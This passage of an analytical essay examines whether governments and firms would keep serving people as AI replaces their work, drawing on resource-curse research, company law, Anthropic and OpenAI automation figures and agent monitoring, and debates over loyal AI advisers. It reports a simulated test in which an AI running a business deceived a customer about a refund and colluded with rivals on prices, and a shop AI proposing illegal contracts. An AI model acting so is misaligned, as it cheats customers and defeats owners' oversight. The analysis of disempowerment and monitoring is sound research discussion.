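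Autocrats who don't need taxes also differ widely in how they treat their people. Oman and Equatorial Guinea had similar resource income per person between 1995 and 2014, slightly over $8,000 a year, and each had been under the same ruler since the 1970s. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109. *Position* includes Oman and Saudi Arabia among the oil states where most citizens live in abject poverty, but Oman's record makes that claim hard to believe.

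Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who made this comparison, think that rulers share oil wealth when they face a serious threat of revolt. If they are right, Oman's government needed its people to stay peaceful, even though it didn't need their taxes. AI could remove that need too if it let a government detect and prevent revolts cheaply. An oil state still needs people to run its police and hospitals, so even Equatorial Guinea shows only part of what might happen with AI.

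### States that were already democratic

Oil seems to do much less harm to countries that already hold their leaders to account. Wiens, Poast and Clark (2014), in *The Political Resource Curse*, studied 166 countries from 1816 to 2006. They estimated how a country's chance of being a democracy in a given year depended on how much of its economy came from natural resources, and let this effect differ between countries that had been democracies the year before and those that had been autocracies.

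Greater dependence on resources made an autocracy less likely to become a democracy, but had no appreciable effect on whether a democracy survived. In *Resource Windfalls, Political Regimes and Political Stability*, Caselli and Tesei found the same difference after sudden increases in resource income. Democracies did not change, while autocracies became more autocratic unless they were already deeply entrenched.

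Wiens and colleagues attribute the difference to whether accountable institutions or oil revenue came first. If citizens can already vote leaders out and find out how they spend money, they can supervise the use of oil revenue. If the revenue comes first, rulers can use it to prevent such institutions from developing. Today's democracies would have an advantage because their institutions would be in place before any large income from AI.

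Norway is the best-known example. When it found oil, it had been a stable democracy since independence in 1905 and had a capable and mostly honest civil service. Its government gets about 30% of its revenue from oil and has saved over $1.7 trillion in a national fund, more than $300,000 for each Norwegian. Yet it does not seem to have become less responsive to its citizens, which suggests that governments do not always neglect people whose money they could do without.

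But Norway still depends heavily on its citizens. About 70% of the government's revenue comes from sources other than oil, and Norwegians still serve in its army and staff its courts. Smith and Waldner note that oil arguably paid for decades of democracy in Venezuela too. The country later came under authoritarian rule while its government still relied on oil. Good institutions seem to make a democracy's survival likely without guaranteeing it.

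The statistical evidence is also thinner for democracies than for autocracies. The data that Wiens and colleagues used contain 72 changes from democracy to autocracy, compared with 121 in the other direction, and few democracies have ever relied mainly on oil revenue. A moderate effect on such countries could easily go undetected. Some later estimates that fill in missing data have found that oil revenue makes democracies less stable.

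AI could also replace the people in the institutions that protected Norway. Oil brought the Norwegian government money, but it did not replace the auditors who checked the spending or the soldiers who could have refused to support a coup. The research therefore gives good reason to expect a strong democracy to survive a large new source of income, but it offers little evidence about one that has also handed most public offices to machines.

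### People whose work the state does not need

Pensioners are the hardest case for the fourth premise. A modern government does not need most of them as workers or soldiers, and it typically spends more on them than it collects from them in tax. The same is true of many disabled people. Democracies have still paid pensions and disability benefits for generations, so the strongest version of the premise, that governments serve people only because they need them, is false.

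A defender of the argument could reply that the state needs retired and disabled people indirectly. Workers expect to grow old, any of them could become disabled, and many would have to support their parents if pensions disappeared. A government that cut pensions would therefore anger people whose work it needs. But if the defender treats every act of kindness as hidden need, no evidence could count against the argument. Governments also care for severely disabled people who have no family and may never vote, which is easier to explain by law and ordinary compassion.

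Pensioners also vote, and *How to Count AIs* (2026) argues that people in general will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI even if AI systems control much of the economy. On this view, explicit control such as voting is enough, and pensioners are evidence that it can work without much implicit control.

Whether that is right depends on why governments obey election results. Suppose a president loses an election because pensioners voted against him, and he refuses to leave. He needs soldiers to guard the palace, officials to keep paying salaries and citizens to keep paying taxes. If enough of them refuse, he has to go. Pensioners could not remove him by withdrawing their labour, but other people could, so pensioners' votes are effective partly because they live among people the president needs.

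If machines guarded the palace and paid the salaries, nobody could remove the president in this way. He might still leave because he believed in democracy, or because whoever controlled the machines obeyed the courts. The pensioner example therefore shows that a government can serve a large group it does not need, but not that it would do so if it needed nobody. It counts against the premise more strongly over the next decade or two than it would in a fully automated state.

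Without democracy, a government can do terrible things to people it does not need. Nazi Germany murdered disabled people and described them in its propaganda as a burden on the state. In August 1941, after public protests by Bishop Clemens von Galen and others, Hitler halted the central killing programme, although the murders continued by other means. Historians disagree about how much the protests influenced him. If the protests did influence him, one likely reason is that his government was at war and needed the protesters' loyalty. A government with an army of machines would need that loyalty less.

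### Myerson's argument about the middle class

A government's need for educated people may fall long before it can do without people altogether. The economist Roger Myerson, who won a Nobel prize for his work on how institutions give people incentives, considers this possibility in *An Economic Perspective on the Potential Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He divides workers into two groups that became easy to tell apart during the Covid-19 pandemic. "Networkers" could work from home because they mostly receive information, apply their knowledge to it and send the result to someone else. "Caretakers" had to go out because they look after people, places or things.

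Motors replaced human muscle in the nineteenth century, while electric communication made human minds more useful. Large organisations could send information over long distances, and they needed many educated people to process it. The share of people in such jobs grew greatly in the twentieth century, and Myerson suggests that the resulting larger, literate middle class may have helped democracy spread.

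AI could reverse this trend because it can do what networkers do. A machine trained on examples of how experts respond to digital information can give similar responses. People would then move back towards caretaking jobs. Managing a large company or government department would also cost less, so organisations could grow larger while fewer people directed them. Myerson warns that this concentration of power could undermine vital political institutions unless societies strengthen their local foundations.

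Local institutions are a reasonable place to start, since much caretaking work is local and is likely to need people for longer. Myerson's earlier work on federalism suggests another reason, which is that politicians can prove themselves in local office and then challenge national leaders, giving voters credible alternatives. An automated central government would have more difficulty dismissing a mayor as incompetent if the mayor had run a city's services well. This would help less if every city bought the same machines from the same company, because mayors would then know no more than ministers about how the machines worked.

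The historical part of the argument is plausible but uncertain. The middle class may have helped bring about democracy, but democracy may also have expanded the middle class by paying for schools. India introduced universal suffrage when fewer than one in five of its people could read, so a democracy can begin without a large educated middle class. Such a class may still help people understand what their government is doing. Many of the coordinators in Bonomi's model, who understand policies that affect several fields, are networkers. If they lost their jobs, much of that understanding would be lost.

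It is also unclear whether AI favours large organisations. Cheaper administration helps a national ministry, but it may help a small town more, because the town could never afford its own lawyers and economists. Bullock and colleagues' absent Leviathan depends on a similar effect, in which groups outside the state gain powers that only the state used to have. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, Carvalho (2025) shares Myerson's concern about concentration but treats it as a tail risk, an unlikely but very serious outcome. He also thinks AI could bring abundance and unprecedented freedom.

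If Myerson is right, people's influence would shift before it disappeared. A government that had automated its economists would still need nurses, electricians and police officers, and a strike by nurses would hurt it as much as ever. These workers might gain bargaining power for a while as the tasks that still need people became more important. But they would be less likely than today's officials to notice a fault in a pension regulation. Citizens might therefore keep much of their power to put pressure on the government but find it harder to tell when they should use it.

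### What governments hand to machines now

Governments today are far from doing without people, even where they claim otherwise. In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI system called Diella as a member of his cabinet and promised that it would make public contracts "100% incorruptible". DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025) reports that the president's decree appointing the cabinet did not list Diella and made Rama responsible for setting up and running the "virtual minister". Albania's constitution requires every minister to be a natural person, and there was no evidence that Diella made any real decisions. It had begun as an assistant on the government's website and still gave users simple answers there.

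Diella was still a chatbot the following February, according to *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania* (Shehu, 2026). Two months earlier, a court had ordered measures including house arrest against senior officials of the agency that runs it, as part of an investigation into public contracts. The allegations do not concern Diella itself, but they show why an incorruptible machine would not be enough to prevent corruption in public contracts. People choose its data, set its instructions and decide when to ignore it, and investigators must be able to find out who those people are.

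Rama has since announced a more serious role for Diella. In the speech accompanying the Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, he said work was about to start on a new system for buying goods and services. Diella would oversee the technical requirements for each contract, the calculation of its maximum price, and the examination and scoring of bids. It would also keep a file on every company, drawn from more than 40 public registers. The government says people will still make the decisions, although 24 Orë's *Rama* reports that the prime minister aims for a process run entirely through AI.

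In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the officials would keep formal authority but could lose much of their real authority. An official who signs a contract after Diella has written the requirements, set the price limit and scored the bids has few decisions left to make. The effect on citizens depends partly on what Diella replaces. If officials had been taking bribes to write requirements that only one company could meet, Albanians might be better off with the machine. They would still need a way to challenge a requirement that unfairly excluded someone, and a person able to judge the challenge.

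The United Arab Emirates wants to use AI in lawmaking. In November 2026 the secretary-general of its cabinet said the government was developing a system for "legislative intelligence", according to Al Bayan's *مريم الحمادي* (2026). Kulveit and colleagues worry that if machines draft and interpret laws, the law could become so complicated that people need a machine's help to deal with it. A pensioner contesting a decision might then have to ask one AI system to explain what another had written.

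A new federal law limits the UAE government's use of AI. The National's *UAE issues new rules for AI use in federal government* (8 December 2026) reports that people must review the decisions, recommendations and procedures that AI systems produce, and that these systems may not take over the roles or decision-making powers of government authorities. If reviewers have enough time and knowledge, the law could help officials keep real as well as formal authority.

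It would not give citizens more control over those officials. The Emirates are oil-rich monarchies whose people do not elect the government, and the law protects the powers of existing authorities. A government can therefore keep people in charge of every machine it uses and still depend less each year on the rest of the population.

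## Firms run by machines and the people who own, staff and buy from them

A company needs people for many of the same reasons a government does, but it can also go bankrupt. If the freight company's drivers or customers leave, it may fail within a year, so it usually has to respond to them faster than a ministry responds to pensioners. This makes the fourth premise, that institutions serve people partly because they need them, easier to believe about firms.

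People can control a company in four ways. Owners can vote out its directors or sell their shares, workers can leave or strike, customers can buy from someone else, and courts and regulators can punish it for breaking the law. Owners, courts and regulators have mostly explicit control, while workers and customers have mostly implicit control.

Kulveit and colleagues use two figures to show how much the economy depends on people. Household spending makes up about 70% of US GDP, and workers' pay has made up about 60% of GDP for over a century. The two are connected because most customers get their money by working.

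### How each hold could weaken

Shareholders have never followed everything their managers do. They look at profits and the share price, and rely on professional investors to spot badly run companies and demand changes. Suppose the machines running a freight company propose to lose money for six years while building a new network of depots. Today an investor's analysts could check the forecasts and call the plan foolish. If no analyst could follow the plan, investors would have to wait six years to see whether it worked, or ask another machine to assess it.

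Many shareholders could not stop the plan even if they understood it. The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* notes that shares that give founders extra votes have become common in technology firms. Mark Zuckerberg has them at Meta and Evan Spiegel at Snap.

Workers have influence because they are costly to replace. If replacing a planner would cost a freight company $30,000, the company should be willing to spend up to that amount on better terms to keep the planner from resigning. If a machine can take over the next morning for $500, the company should be willing to spend only $500. The planner could still refuse to do something illegal, but refusing would no longer delay it.

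Customers could lose influence without becoming poorer. In the invented economy below, output triples while the share paid in wages falls from 60% to 20%. Workers spend five sixths of their income and owners spend half of theirs.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Total output | $100 | $300 |
| Wages | $60 | $60 |
| Workers' spending | $50 | $50 |
| Owners' spending | $20 | $120 |
| Workers' share of household spending | 71% | 29% |

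Workers can buy as much as before, but companies now have much more reason to please owners. Kulveit and colleagues call this kind of change relative disempowerment, in which people stay well off while their share of economic influence shrinks. In their version, AI systems also control a growing share of resources, so the influence that workers lose need not go to other people.

Absolute disempowerment means people struggle to meet basic needs in a rich economy. This could happen if AI companies bid up the price of land, energy and raw materials. Suppose the workers in the table spend $20 of their $50 on housing, food and heating. If those prices tripled, these would cost $60, more than the workers' entire budget. Entertainment might become almost free at the same time, so average prices would be a poor guide to how people were doing.

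Laws written for human managers and workers constrain firms less when machines do those jobs. Kulveit and colleagues point out that firms employing people must comply with rules on minimum wages, safety standards and social security contributions, few of which have an equivalent for AI. Some of these rules can lapse without harm. For example, American law limits how long truck drivers may drive because tired people crash, a reason that doesn't apply to self-driving trucks.

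Competition law is a more worrying case. It mainly punishes companies for agreeing to keep prices high, and investigators look for the meetings and messages in which people agreed. In a 2020 study by the economist Emilio Calvano and colleagues, simple pricing programs competing in a simulated market learned to charge more than competitive prices without communicating. If companies' programs did the same, customers would overpay, as they would with a cartel, but a prosecutor might find no agreement to punish.

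### What company law asks of directors

Under company law, a machine can recommend decisions such as closing a depot, but it cannot sit on the board that approves them. Delaware, where most large American companies are incorporated, requires every director to be a natural person. Britain requires at least one director to be a natural person, and directors must exercise independent judgement and reasonable care.

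Courts have sometimes punished directors for approving things they did not understand. In 1985 the Delaware Supreme Court held the directors of Trans Union liable for agreeing to sell the company after a two-hour meeting, without reading the merger agreement. In 2011 an Australian court found that the directors of the property group Centro had broken the law by approving accounts that listed about A$1.5 billion of short-term debt as long-term. The directors had relied on their managers and auditors, but the court said they should have read the accounts carefully enough to notice the error themselves.

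These cases give directors only a limited incentive to study what they approve. After the Trans Union case, Delaware let companies protect directors from paying damages for carelessness, and the Australian court imposed no penalty on Centro's non-executive directors. Delaware also protects directors who rely in good faith on the advice of properly chosen experts. The statute refers to officers, employees and other persons, so it is unclear how far it covers advice directly from a machine.

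Both courts assumed that a diligent director could have understood the documents. If no person could understand the machines' plans, judges would have to choose between holding every director liable and letting directors rely on machines. The second choice would preserve the directors' formal authority but give them little reason to develop real authority.

A company might even operate without human owners. The law professor Shawn Bayern has argued that some US states' laws on limited liability companies would let software run one that no longer had any human members. Other lawyers dispute this. Kulveit and colleagues also raise the possibility that some AI systems could effectively own themselves, which would end control by human owners entirely.

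### Waiting two days for approval

Human oversight costs a firm the reviewer's wages and any business it loses while customers wait. Suppose two freight companies use the same machines to quote prices. One sends each quote within ten minutes, while the other waits two days for a manager to approve it. Each day, half of the customers who are still waiting accept another offer, so only a quarter are left when the slower company sends its quote.

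The fast company signs all 1,000 possible contracts, and the slow one signs 250. Each contract earns $400, and each review costs $20. One quote in a hundred contains a serious mistake, which the manager always catches. A third company sends most quotes immediately but has a manager approve the riskiest 5%, which contain half of the mistakes.

| What the manager approves | Contracts signed | Profit if a mistake costs $1,000 | Profit if it costs $10,000 | Profit if it costs $50,000 |
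|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1,000 | $390,000 | $300,000 | −$100,000 |
| Every quote | 250 | $80,000 | $80,000 | $80,000 |
| The riskiest 5% | About 960 | $379,000 | $334,000 | $134,000 |

Full approval is more profitable than no approval only if a mistake costs the company more than $32,000. If every customer were willing to wait, that figure would be $2,000. Customers lost to the delay therefore cost the company far more than the manager's wages, and hiring more managers would help only if it shortened the wait.

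Liability, customer trust or regulation could keep the slower company in business. Strict liability would help by making companies pay for the harm their mistakes cause others. Trust would help if customers valued the manager's approval. When a mistake costs $10,000, the slow company would match the fast one if 80% of its customers waited, or if only a quarter waited but each paid $880 more per contract. Regulation could require every company to wait, though customers might then turn to foreign companies that didn't have to.

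MIT Sloan (2026), summarising *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, expects liability rules and the ability to verify work to become important sources of value. If so, a company could charge for careful checking instead of treating it as a cost. One precedent is the American stock exchange IEX, which delays incoming orders by 350 millionths of a second to protect investors from faster traders. It has operated as an exchange since 2016 but handles only a few percent of American share trading.

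The third company does best over a wide range of costs, so competition doesn't have to eliminate human approval. But competition pushes companies to require approval only for decisions that could cost them a lot, which may not include closing a depot.

### The firms furthest along

AI companies have handed more of their own work to machines than most firms have. Claude wrote more than 90% of the code contributed at Anthropic in September 2026, according to the stock-market filing described in 金融界's *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026). In the third quarter, each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day as in 2024. The amount of code is a poor measure of useful work, but no engineer could read 45 times as much code as before.

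IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports that by August, Claude led about 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, which includes more than writing code. That share was less than 1% in February. Leading means that Claude does most of a task from a general instruction while a person only supervises. Claude was at least a collaborator in over 90% of the work, but it did none of the work with complete autonomy.

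Anthropic based these figures on about 15,000 tasks from its internal records. Claude investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated how automated it was. The ratings could be too high or too low, since a model may misjudge its own contribution. Such errors would not easily explain a rise from under 1% to 26%, provided that Anthropic used the same method for both months.

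Machines also do most of the supervising at Anthropic. IT之家 reports that a monitoring system checks agents' actions before they happen, and that in August it blocked about one in 47,000 of the more than a billion actions it checked. Another system reviews finished work and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for a closer look. About 50 of these, or one in 2,000, reach a person. This may be a sensible use of people's time if the monitors rank the transcripts well.

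In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic says it also plans to place independent evaluators inside the company with roughly the same access as its own risk teams. That would give the public something like a second expert opinion, if the evaluators can understand what they see.

OpenAI's researchers use 3.1 days of agents' work for every day of their own, Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*. OpenAI says people still set its research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to expand, pause or release a system. Researchers rarely hand high-level planning over to agents. People had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that took agents four to eight hours.

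These are the decisions that matter most for control, so OpenAI's account is fairly reassuring about the present. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) found a similar pattern in a wider set of data. In about 400,000 coding sessions, people usually decided what to do while Claude decided how to do it. Claude also did more work per instruction for people who knew more about the subject, so expertise still helps people direct machines, at least in coding.

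The division may not last. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an internal test of whether Claude could choose a better next step than a human researcher at difficult points in real projects. Claude's score rose from 51% in November 2025 to 64% in April 2026. If a machine usually chooses better, a researcher needs a good reason to overrule it, and the researcher's right to decide may come to resemble the Ming emperors' right to rewrite a draft.

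Competition partly drives this. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as a claim that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless it automates its own research, and concludes that Anthropic will not slow down alone. This is close to what the second premise predicts, although a company selling shares has its own reasons to stress how much it will automate.

Kahn reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, sees a pressure in the other direction, because he expects progress to depend increasingly on whether developers trust their ability to monitor AI systems. One important method, reading a model's written reasoning, is becoming less reliable. Pachocki hopes that companies will slow down voluntarily until they agree on safety standards, and wants their safety policies to become mandatory. In the freight example, a mandatory policy would require every company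 to wait for approval.

### Shops run by AI

Running a business takes more varied skills than writing code. In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, let Claude run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Claude chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers, while people did the physical work. The first version lost money. It ignored an offer of $100 for drinks that would have cost about $15, sold metal cubes for less than it paid for them, and gave a staff discount although nearly all its customers were staff.

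By December 2025, newer models, better tools and fixed procedures had made the shop mostly profitable. The AI running it still needed people to point out when its plans were illegal. It was ready to make a contract fixing the price of onions for future delivery, which the United States has banned since 1958, and it offered a security guard less than California's minimum wage.

Reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* had a version of the shop in their newsroom and talked it into giving away its stock. They even forged a document in which the board suspended the powers of the AI chief executive. Almost anyone could control the shop, which is the reverse of the danger in the fourth premise. But owners also lack control of a machine that cannot tell them from its customers.

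More capable models have been harder to cheat and sometimes more willing to cheat others. In February 2026, Andon Labs tested Claude Opus 4.6 in a simulated vending business and told it to do whatever it took to make money. Over a simulated year, it turned $500 into about $8,000 on average. It also promised a customer a refund that it never sent and arranged with competing machines to keep prices high. Several newer models have replaced Opus 4.6, and a model may behave differently if it suspects that the customers are not real. But the test illustrates how a machine manager could please a firm's owners while cheating its customers.

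In April 2026, Andon Labs opened a shop in San Francisco with an AI manager called Luna, which interviewed and hired people to work there. Luna manages these workers, but Andon Labs is their legal employer, so they can still sue the company.

### From doing the work to supervising it

The change has been less dramatic in most companies. *Humans in the Loop* (Armstrong and Shah, 2026), which reports on three years of MIT research into how companies use generative AI, finds that professional and technical workers increasingly oversee a process instead of carrying it out themselves. The research found no consistent change in the skills these jobs require (EconoTimes, *Researchers Warn AI Delegation Could Erode Human Influence*, 2026).

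Supervising machines can be a good job or a bad one. People who run nuclear plants have interesting, well-paid work, while people who watch over factory machines often earn less. *Humans in the Loop* predicts a similar range with generative AI, from tedious checking of text to work that requires skill in finding faults. Companies have used the same technology in quite different ways, so managers can influence which kind of job they create.

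A supervisor may gain bargaining power, because one person's absence can stop the work of many machines. But the company can find a replacement more easily if the job is mostly pressing "approve". Even highly skilled workers can lose a dispute with their employer. In 1981 President Reagan dismissed more than 11,000 striking American air traffic controllers. Managers, military controllers and controllers who had not joined the strike kept a reduced number of flights going.

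AI can also weaken workers' ties to one another. Some companies in the MIT research used it to predict what experts in other departments would say, so that one employee could do a project that once needed a team. This saves time but gives colleagues fewer chances to object. Armstrong and Shah also warn that workers may use AI to produce impressive work that hides errors or their own lack of understanding. A manager who relies on such a worker to supervise the machines has no effective check on them.

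### Living on capital

If work stops paying, people might live on capital instead. They could own shares in the companies that use AI, collect the profits, and use machines to invest and vote on their behalf. Companies would still work for people, because people would own them. A household with $200,000 in shares would receive $8,000 a year at a return of 4%, and $24,000 if automation raised the return to 12%.

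Machines could also make small shareholders better owners. Investigating a company's decisions now costs them more than it is worth, but it might be worthwhile if a machine could do it for $20. Millions of small shareholders could then base their votes on proper research, which hardly any of them do now. Shareholders might gain more control over companies than they have ever had, as long as the machines gave sound advice and the votes counted.

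The most obvious difficulty is that many people own very little. According to the US Federal Reserve, the richest tenth of American households hold nearly 90% of household-owned shares, and the poorest half hold about 1%. For most people, capital income could replace wages only if someone gave them capital. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) reports that Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a US national investment fund in June 2026. Such a fund would spread capital income more widely, but the government would probably cast the shareholder votes.

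Small investors have also had little access to the companies that matter most. American rules largely reserve shares in private companies for people with high incomes or more than $1 million in assets besides their home. Investors valued Anthropic at $61.5 billion in March 2025, and before its November 2026 stock-market listing it was reportedly expected to be worth $1.5 trillion or more. New investment explains part of that increase, but the public missed most of the rest. Randall (2026), in *Anthropic IPO opens retail access to AI at scale*, describes the listing as the first chance for individual investors to own part of a leading AI developer.

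Anthropic's stock market listing weakens this objection. The company set aside up to 20% of the shares on offer for individual investors (Revell, 2026, *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*). Many Americans will eventually own shares in the company through the index funds in their retirement accounts (Revell, 2026, *Anthropic makes stock market debut*).

Owning shares does not bring much control, though. *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic's seven founders jointly hold a single share with 50.1% of the votes. A trust elects most of the board. Anthropic designed this structure partly to protect its mission from pressure for profit, and the public may benefit if the founders and trustees use their power well. But a small shareholder with a perfect AI adviser still could not outvote them. Kulveit and colleagues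 would call this relative disempowerment.

Shareholders also depend on the state, because a share is a legal claim that is worth something only while courts enforce it. In 2008 Argentina took over nearly $30 billion in private pension savings, and two years later Hungary took over most of its citizens' private pension funds. Both governments were short of money, and both gave savers a claim on the state pension in return. They did this even though they were elected and still needed their citizens' work and taxes. People who lived entirely on capital would have no wages to fall back on if a government stopped protecting their property, and no labour to withhold in protest.

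## Whether loyal machine advisers would keep people in control

The pensions minister cannot judge the regulations that machines draft, but could ask another machine about them. A loyal adviser could explain which pensioners a regulation would hurt and what the official summary left out. It could also warn that the ministry was about to lose the last people who could decide a claim, and suggest how to prevent this. If advisers do what their users want, machines that know more than people could strengthen human control.

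This objection is hard to answer because it is compatible with so much of the argument. Even if machines outperform people in every profession and people can't check the work themselves, a machine on their side could check it for them. A patient controls a surgeon partly through a second surgeon, and a minister would use the machine adviser in the same way.

### The case for loyal advisers

Davidson thinks that convincing stories of gradual disempowerment depend on one of two other problems, either AI systems that are misaligned with their users or a few people ending up with most of the power. He expects wealth, formal power and truthful AI advisers to protect those few. The American and Chinese presidents, for example, would also deal with each other repeatedly, so either could punish the other for breaking an agreement.

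Davidson also doubts that competition forces owners to give up control. The freight company that waited two days for a manager's approval lost most of its customers. Its owners could instead let machines run everything at full speed and keep the profits. On this view, owners don't need to approve each quote as long as they decide what happens to the money.

If machines are aligned and know more than people, refusing to hand over decisions could be a worse mistake than handing them over. Davidson compares human decision-making in such a world to letting a ten-year-old make big decisions. If a minister insisted on writing a pension reform that an aligned machine would write more fairly, pensioners would be worse off. Davidson cares whether decisions are good for people and what they would have wanted, not whether people make them.

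Handing over a decision need not be permanent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts people as permanently disempowered only if they lose their influence and have no realistic way of getting it back. A minister who could take the work back next month has only delegated it. But the ministry that went from 1,250 reviewers to 13 lost most of its ability to take the work back, even though it kept the right to do so.

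Davidson's argument applies mainly to presidents and chief executives. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, proposed something similar for everyone in *The best approaches for mitigating “the intelligence curse” (or gradual disempowerment)*, a set of quick guesses from May 2025. He thinks most of these concerns would disappear if every person had a competitive AI representative aligned with them before people lost their influence. It would notice when shareholders were losing control of a company or voters were about to lose control of a democracy. It could also invest its user's savings as well as a billionaire's machine would, so someone with a millionth of the world's wealth could keep about that share.

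A machine representative is much less useful if it is really loyal to the company that made it. Greenblatt therefore wants AI companies to let outside firms retrain their models, so that the firms can compete to offer the most loyal version. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* suggests that such machines could also represent people in lawmaking. A pensioner's machine could read every draft regulation and object to the one that mattered. The ministry might learn more about pensioners' interests from such objections than from an election every few years.

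### Whom the machines are loyal to

Machine advisers can be "aligned" with different people or organisations. Suppose the pensions minister has approved a bad regulation. A machine loyal to the minister might help hide the mistake. One loyal to the office of minister would help whoever held it to correct the mistake, and one loyal to the ministry might protect the ministry's budget and reputation.

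In a comment on *thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, Kulveit expects that if the US government's machines serve the state in general, no person will have real power and people will merely sign what the machines produce. If the machines serve the president personally, he thinks the country will move towards dictatorship, and he expects both the state and its citizens to fight this. He thinks the first outcome is likely because institutions will align machines with their own interests. He also thinks the nominal head of a large organisation already often serves it more than they control it.

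Davidson responds by asking why the people in charge would let this happen, since they could see the machines becoming loyal to the state instead of to them and change the machines' goals. Davidson also asks why machines that did serve the state wouldn't pursue its formal goals, such as protecting its people.

The first question is strong for companies, since a founder with most of the votes could order the change tomorrow. It is weaker for a constitutional government. A president who could redirect the government's machines without anyone else's agreement would be close to the dictator Kulveit describes, so a legislature or court would probably have to agree to any change. They could judge a change well only if they had their own advisers. Legislators who asked the government's machines whether those machines had drifted would be no better placed than the pensions minister.

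The state's formal goals would also leave most policy choices open. A machine that cut pensions to pay for a larger army could truthfully say that it was protecting the people.

Office-holders might also foresee losing control and accept it. Another co-author of the Kulveit paper, replying to Davidson, imagines leaders who agree to be rich and powerful for a hundred years and then let their machines take over. Each leader who accepts such a deal pressures the others to do the same, because they need power now to have any later. Even leaders who want to cooperate would have to divide the gains, and there may be no clearly correct way to do it.

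Truthful advisers also help leaders only if the leaders listen to them. One commenter on Davidson's notes points out that political leaders regularly appoint bad advisers today. Someone replying conceded that AI advisers might fail to warn people adequately about a future much worse than they could have had, and considered this more plausible than a failure to warn them that everyone was about to die. Davidson's case is therefore better at ruling out sudden ruin for leaders than a slow loss of influence for everyone else.

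Davidson's choice between misaligned machines and concentrated power may also be too simple. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that control is not always zero-sum, and that several parties can lose it at once. For example, if the president, the legislature and the courts all took advice from one company's model, the same flaw could mislead all three, and none would gain the control the others lost. Davidson could fairly call that flaw misalignment, but it might be much smaller than the word suggests, and no machine would have to seek power.

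### When organisations have machines too

Kulveit doubts that personal advisers would keep people in control, even if each served its user perfectly, because firms and governments would have machines too. In *Individual AI representatives don’t solve Gradual Disempowerement* (June 2025), he imagines a world in which individuals have 60% of the agency (roughly, the ability to pursue and achieve goals) and firms and states have 20% each. He stresses that the numbers are illustrative.

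The table adds some invented gains from AI. The first row gives everyone the same help, and the others vary how much organisations gain.

| Individuals' agency grows | Firms' and states' agency grows | Individuals' share | Firms' share | States' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 10 times | 60% | 20% | 20% |
| 10 times | 5 times | 75% | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| 10 times | 15 times | 50% | 25% | 25% |
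| 10 times | 40 times | 27% | 36% | 36% |

Individuals become ten times more capable in every row, but in the last row their share falls by more than half. Their share drops below 50% whenever organisations gain more than one and a half times as much as they do. A person could therefore find an AI adviser enormously helpful and still end up with a smaller share.

Kulveit expects organisations to gain more than individuals, partly because they can buy more computing power. If you sue a large company today, it can hire better lawyers, but they are still people and you might outwit them. If your cheap model faced the company's most expensive one, he expects yours would lose.

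Whether loyal machine advisers would keep people in control depends on how much an advantage in computing is worth. Suppose an organisation uses a thousand times as much computing as you do. If each tenfold increase makes an adviser 20% more effective, the organisation's adviser is about 73% more effective than yours, and individuals in the illustration lose their majority. If each tenfold increase adds only 10%, the organisation's adviser is about 33% more effective, and individuals keep a majority of about 53%. Kulveit accepts that the answer is unclear. His research group tried to study it by having AI systems of different abilities bargain, but a lack of money reduced the work to almost nothing.

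The value of extra computing power probably also depends on the dispute. A pensioner whose claim plainly meets the rules needs only an adviser good enough to show that it does, and a cleverer opponent may not change the result. In lobbying over what the rules should be, there is no point at which an adviser is good enough, so an organisation might keep gaining from a better machine.

Kulveit's next reason is that relying on human brains holds organisations back more than individuals. A company has to divide its thinking among many people, who misunderstand one another and wait for decisions, while a person's brain already runs that person rather well. Machines could remove most of the company's problems with coordination, and Kulveit would bet that it is easier to "upload" Google than to upload you. This would increase the company's share of influence only if internal delays are a large part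 of what limits it now, which is plausible for a government ministry but less so for a small freight company.

His last reason is that a freight company's machines can all follow one plan to close a depot, while each resident's adviser serves someone with different wishes. But the company already coordinates fairly well, so residents may have more to gain from better coordination. If 10,000 advisers could agree overnight on a joint offer to keep the depot open, the town could bargain in a way it never could before. A commenter on Kulveit's post similarly argues that AI representatives with shared values could coordinate much better than human negotiators.

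Duvenaud thinks his view depends on this question. He doubts that even fully aligned representatives would solve collective problems in people's favour. He isn't certain, because he doesn't know whether such problems get easier or harder as everyone gets smarter. In an arms race, for instance, better diplomats might find a settlement, or they might compete to make threats that nobody could withdraw. The less capable side might also refuse a complicated deal because it feared a trap.

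Kulveit's illustration leaves out who controls the firms and states. If shareholders and voters still direct them, some of the agency the organisations gain also belongs to people. Another commenter asks why companies would end up doing things that were catastrophic for their shareholders. The 60/20/20 split doesn't help answer this because it counts organisations as separate from people. The illustration works better as a warning that most people, who own few shares, could lose power than as an argument that everyone will.

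Personal representatives might also arrive too late. A critic of Greenblatt's proposal argues that as long as machines need skilful users, corporate lawyers and government officials will get more from them than an ordinary worker can. By the time skill no longer matters, the critic argues, machines may have replaced the worker, who would then have little to bargain with even with good advice. Greenblatt is also unsure whether good advisers would come before much of the loss had occurred. Another commenter replies that some powerful people would want to stop the others from taking everything, and that workers who still had votes could be useful allies to them.

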